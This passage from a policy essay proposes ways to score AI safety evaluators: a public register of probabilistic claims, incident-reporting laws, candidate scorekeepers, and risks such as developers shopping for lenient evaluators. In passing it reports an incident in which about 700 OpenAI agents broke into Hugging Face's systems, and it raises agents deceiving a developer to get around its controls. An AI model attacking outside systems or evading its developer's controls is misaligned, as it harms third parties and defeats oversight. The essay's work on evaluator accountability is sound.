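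| Brier score (lower is better) | Kestrel | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 0.109 | 0.223 |
| Severe claims | 0.183 | 0.070 |
| All claims, counted equally | 0.127 | 0.185 |
| All claims, severe ones counted five times | 0.155 | 0.127 |

Kestrel ranks above Heron if every claim counts equally, but the order reverses once severe claims count more than about three times as much as other claims. A company worried about everyday misuse might reasonably prefer Kestrel, while a government worried about disasters might prefer Heron.

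Heron's lead also depends on just two events. If one of them hadn't happened, Kestrel would be ahead even with severe claims counted five times. Heron would overtake it only if severe claims were counted about 125 times.

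## Who would keep the score, from what data, and how could it be gamed?

Kestrel and Heron could be ranked only because they recorded their probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes. Real evaluators have no public register for this. University researchers could start one now from published reports, but they would soon run short of outcomes because most of the incident reports that new laws require are confidential. Scores would also give evaluators and developers new reasons to behave badly, and the remedies have had mixed results in other fields.

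### What a register would record

A good register entry lets a stranger settle the claim later without asking the evaluator what it meant. The example below shows how METR's June 2026 reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring might have looked as a register entry. METR gave no probability or deadline, so the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If 100 or more OpenAI agents attack another organisation's systems, OpenAI will identify them within seven days |
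| Probability | 80% |
| Period | 26 June to 26 December 2026 |
| Systems covered | All models that OpenAI runs, including in training and tests |
| Access | Incidents that OpenAI chose to share |
| Redactions | None that affect the claim |
| If no such attack happens | The entry is void |
| Who settles it | Two outside readers, and an arbitrator if they disagree |

The Hugging Face break-in would have settled this claim without any argument over whether the reassurance covered test runs. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI linked them to the attack nine days after it began. METR's Brier score would have been 0.64, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

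A model's name doesn't fully identify the system. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by the nonprofit AVERI with contributors from many other organisations, warns that a company runs many versions of its models at once. Changes to filters, tools or instructions can also alter the risk while the underlying model stays the same. The paper recommends that every finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. That would help readers, but an evaluator could write conditions so narrow that most of its claims lapse before they are tested. A register should therefore show what share of each evaluator's claims lapsed.

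Some claims have to stay secret for a while. For example, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about OpenAI's internal models. If its contract allowed, it could still publish a hash of each claim, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one word would change the code, so readers could confirm that the text Transluce later released was the original. The register would have to list every hashed claim and set a date for releasing its text. Otherwise an evaluator could hash one claim that a model is safe and another that it is dangerous, then release only the one that proved right.

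Disputes are certain, because someone has to decide whether an incident fell within a claim's scope. AVERI's paper recommends arbitration when an auditor and a company can't agree on a finding or a redaction, and a register could also use arbitration for disputed outcomes. The scorekeeper could also hide the evaluators' names from the graders, have two people grade each claim separately, and publish how often the two agreed.

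### What reports disclose now

Reports have tended to leave out much of this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that evaluations come with a standard card stating who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they disclosed each item, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account, but didn't judge the quality of the evaluations.

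The reports averaged 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and most of the rest came from developers. None of those seven scored above zero for selection and payment, and only three did for access.

Some evaluators have improved since then. For example, METR now has a page disclosing conflicts of interest, and Transluce will document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard. But even a complete audit card wouldn't make a report scorable. It would include when a finding will become obsolete, which helps set the scoring period, but it wouldn't have to include a probability or a rule for deciding whether the finding proved right. It would also include the auditors' track record, meaning their experience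 conducting evaluations, but only three of the 20 reports gave any such background.

For the access field, a register could use the four "AI Assurance Levels" in AVERI's paper:

- **AAL-1** is an audit of one system, usually lasting a few weeks, through an API and with a little private information. In January 2026 the paper called this the peak of current practice.
- **AAL-2** takes months and adds extensive internal documents, interviews with staff across the company and some continuous monitoring.
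- **AAL-3** is a multiyear engagement with full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern.
- **AAL-4** is continuous verification designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

The scale's two highest levels aren't yet feasible. A register could test whether the scale measures what it is supposed to. If AAL-2 audits proved wrong as often as AAL-1 audits of similar claims, the extra access would not be making auditors more accurate.

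### Where the outcomes would come from

California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

| Source of outcomes | Status in December 2026 | Who can see the reports | Can outsiders link them to an evaluation? |
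|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State officials; the public gets anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | State officials | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Rarely |
| Public incident databases | Voluntary | Anyone | Sometimes |
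| Developers' flaw-reporting schemes | Voluntary | The developer, and sometimes the public later | Sometimes |
| Independent investigations | Usually by the developer's invitation | Anyone, after redaction | Usually |

An official who read every California report would still see only some of the relevant events. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Posting a safeguard bypass online wouldn't normally qualify, although many of the narrow claims that would make evaluators easier to score are about bypasses.

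California requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't specifically require the model's exact version or earlier evaluations of that version. Other governments may copy these rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

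There is no equivalent federal law. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a confidential report within 72 hours and give the public only anonymised yearly totals. But it would let the responsible official require additional information by regulation, and the official could use that power to require the exact model version and the evaluations that covered it. The agency could then match incidents with claims itself and publish the grades but not the reports.

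Anyone can read the public databases, but their entries are often too vague to use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 schemes for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor and schemes run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Most schemes recorded only the model's name or left other details to an open-ended box. Claude, for example, comes in many versions and modes, and people can reach it through a website, an API or other companies' products. A scorer who knows only that "Claude" did something harmful can't tell which evaluation, if any, covered it.

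The schemes also differ in what they accept. Google's reward programme for security flaws covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about content elsewhere. A scorer would need to combine several schemes to avoid missing whole categories of failure, and would then have to remove duplicates. Longpre and colleagues built a form that produces one machine-readable report and can send it to several developers and databases. If reporters adopt it widely, the form could help build track records more than another confidential reporting law would, though it still depends on volunteers.

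Investigations provide the most detail. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in made it possible to grade some earlier claims, but OpenAI invited the investigators and set the period they examined.

### Who could keep the score?

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Independence | Who would check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Auditor of auditors" | Evaluators' files, if a law allowed it | Would have to recruit from a small field | Good, if most of its board and money came from outside the industry | The governments that approve its standards |
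| Accreditation body | Methods and staff records of evaluators that apply | Strong on testing practice, weak on frontier AI | Fairly good, though applicants pay fees | Accreditation bodies in other countries |
| Association of evaluators | Whatever its members share | Excellent | Poor | Nobody at present |
| Government agency | Potentially the best, including incident reports | Good in a few countries | Free of industry money but exposed to politics | Legislators and public auditors |
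| Insurers | Claims and clients' records | Strong on losses, weaker on models | Good, since errors cost them money | Insurance regulators |
| Academic researchers | Mostly public material | Good | Good, depending on funders | Other researchers, if the data are public |

AVERI's paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit evaluators, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their credentials. Governments would approve its standards, and several could appoint and remove board members so that no single government controlled it. The body could test an evaluator's work by giving a second evaluator the same access and checking whether it reached the same conclusion.

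This is the strongest proposal for inspecting evaluators, but the body shouldn't also keep their scores. A serious mistake by an evaluator it had accredited would embarrass the body too, so it would have a reason to grade the evaluator's claim leniently. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the organisations the body would oversee. They know the work well, but others should have the final say on how strict the oversight is.

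The paper also describes a public tracker that would show each company's policies, its lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. If the tracker also recorded what happened after each audit, it would begin to form a track record.

Accreditation bodies already assess laboratories against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. The standard calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories, including through known-answer tests where suitable ones exist. The same requirement would suit AI evaluators. But a certificate would show only that an evaluator was competent to run certain tests, not that its judgments of risk were right. Traditional standards also take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. AVERI's proposed accreditation programme would be more specialised, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

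The AI Evaluator Forum could agree on a common format for claims faster than anyone else and could ask its members to start using that format now. But it shouldn't grade its members, since Congress ended that kind of peer review for American audit firms after Enron.

Government institutes such as AISI have the expertise, but they are evaluators themselves, so they would be scoring their own work as well as their peers'. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, doesn't have this conflict. The July FRONTIER text would have the GAO report every year on the market for AI verifiers and their independence, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Congress could also ask it to report on the verifiers' accuracy.

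Insurers have the best incentives to score evaluators accurately, because an insurer that trusts a lenient evaluator pays out on more claims than it expected, and one that trusts an alarmist charges too much and loses customers. But insurers have little reason to share what they learn with competitors. According to AVERI's paper, they will also probably be most useful for ordinary losses from AI products, rather than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers are already trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

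Academic researchers are the only candidates who could begin without a new law or anyone's permission. The Belfer Center's team has already collected 449 reports, though it didn't check whether their findings were correct. It would probably be most practical for a university to run the public register and publish its data openly so that others can check the grades. A body with legal powers could then inspect the files and grade the sealed claims. The university would need money from outside the small group of funders that supports most evaluators.

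### What Congress has proposed

The July text of the FRONTIER Act came closest to holding evaluators accountable for their results. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". To get a licence, applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit an adequate plan covering their methods, their staff's technical qualifications and how they would keep up with new technology. The listed requirements don't include a record of accurate judgments.

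The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer hadn't made the fix. This is a sensible way to separate the verifier's errors from the developer's.

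The standard itself makes verifiers hard to judge. Trahan's office explains that mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither an accident nor a year without one would prove whether a model had met that standard. Officials would have to decide after every failure, probably under heavy political pressure. They could judge verifiers more fairly on specific claims with probabilities attached.

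Two of the bill's rules would help a scorekeeper. Verifiers would send their assessments to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften an assessment before an official had a dated copy. For the separate compliance audits the bill requires, developers would have to describe and justify their redactions and keep the redacted material for at least five years. A later reviewer could then check whether the redacted passages would have changed the grade.

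The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and two rivals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law, the government would employ many of the people whose judgments needed scoring, which would strengthen the case for a scorekeeper outside the executive branch.

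Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would not require evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government would then have no licence to revoke after an evaluator missed a serious problem, so a public track record would matter more.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would include classified third-party assessments and "blind model evaluations" where feasible, according to the text on congress.wiki. Classification would protect dangerous details, but only people with security clearance could check how accurate those assessors were.

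### How scoring could backfire

An evaluator can protect its score most easily by saying nothing that events could contradict. A register can discourage this by showing how many of an evaluator's reports contain no scorable claim, and regulators could give all evaluators the same few questions to answer with probabilities. Weather forecasters have worked this way for decades. But when the Dodd-Frank Act made credit rating agencies liable for ratings that appeared in bond documents, the agencies withheld their ratings from those documents. Evaluators are more likely to keep answering if an honest mistake does some damage to their reputation but doesn't expose them to a lawsuit.

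Evaluators could also protect themselves by warning about everything. The July FRONTIER text would encourage this, because a verifier that had reported every conceivable weakness and recommended a fix for each could more easily keep its licence after a failure. The bill doesn't list excessive caution as grounds for revoking a licence.

The remedy is to penalise false alarms as well as misses. Under Gujarat's accuracy bonuses, pollution auditors lost money for erring in either direction, and the bonuses seem to have made them more truthful. To identify false alarms in AI evaluations, someone would have to pay to retest the models that evaluators had warned about.

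Scores could also make evaluators avoid difficult work. Suppose two equally skilled evaluators each give false reassurance on 20% of hard models and 4% of easy ones. One that assesses ten of each should expect 2.4 misses, while one that assesses 20 easy models should expect 0.8 and will look three times as good. In its paper, AVERI worries that the threat of lawsuits will have a similar effect, because a frontier model could do more damage than a small evaluator could pay for. Evaluators might sensibly refuse the riskiest systems, which need outside assessment most.

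A scorer can adjust for difficulty, but the adjustment is imperfect even in surgeons' records, and nobody has much data on which AI models are hard to judge. The paper also suggests legal protection for evaluators who work in good faith and follow best practice. Many technology companies already promise not to punish security researchers who report flaws responsibly, which shows that companies will accept such terms. But evaluators also need protection when they honestly miss a flaw, which those promises don't cover.

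Developers could use public scores to find the most lenient evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose the verifier. Fathom, an organisation that supports the Act, praises it for building "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers", but competition for issuers' business seems to have made credit ratings less accurate. A register could make it easier to spot developers doing this by recording each assignment when it begins, including those that end without a report.

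Limits on how much an evaluator earns from one client are harder to apply to AI evaluation. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but there are few frontier developers, and even an evaluator with six equally large clients would get 17% from each. Assigning evaluators at random would deal more directly with developers shopping for lenient ones. Random assignment was part of the successful package in Gujarat, though the experiment couldn't measure its separate effect. In 2010, Congress asked the SEC to consider a similar system for ratings of complex securities, but the SEC never introduced one.

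Finally, scoring could drive good evaluators out of a field that has too few. Demand for them is about to rise, because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

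A strict rule could quickly reduce the number of evaluators. If a regulator revoked an evaluator's licence after one miss, an evaluator that wrongly reassured 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of losing its licence within 15 independent reports. If the regulator waited for three misses, that chance would fall to 4%, but an evaluator that was wrong 15% of the time would still have a 60% chance of keeping its licence. With so few reports, no threshold will reliably remove the bad evaluators and keep the good ones.

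A miss should therefore lead to an inspection of the evaluator's files before any penalty. The PCAOB's 12-month grace period for quality-control problems works similarly. PCAOB inspections seem to have improved some audits, though the grace period may not be the reason. AVERI's paper also proposes enlarging the field by training academics, including graduate students, and by letting people without accreditation do limited technical work on audits. New evaluators will have no track record, so unless regulators judge them another way, such as with known-answer tests, the established firms will get all the work.
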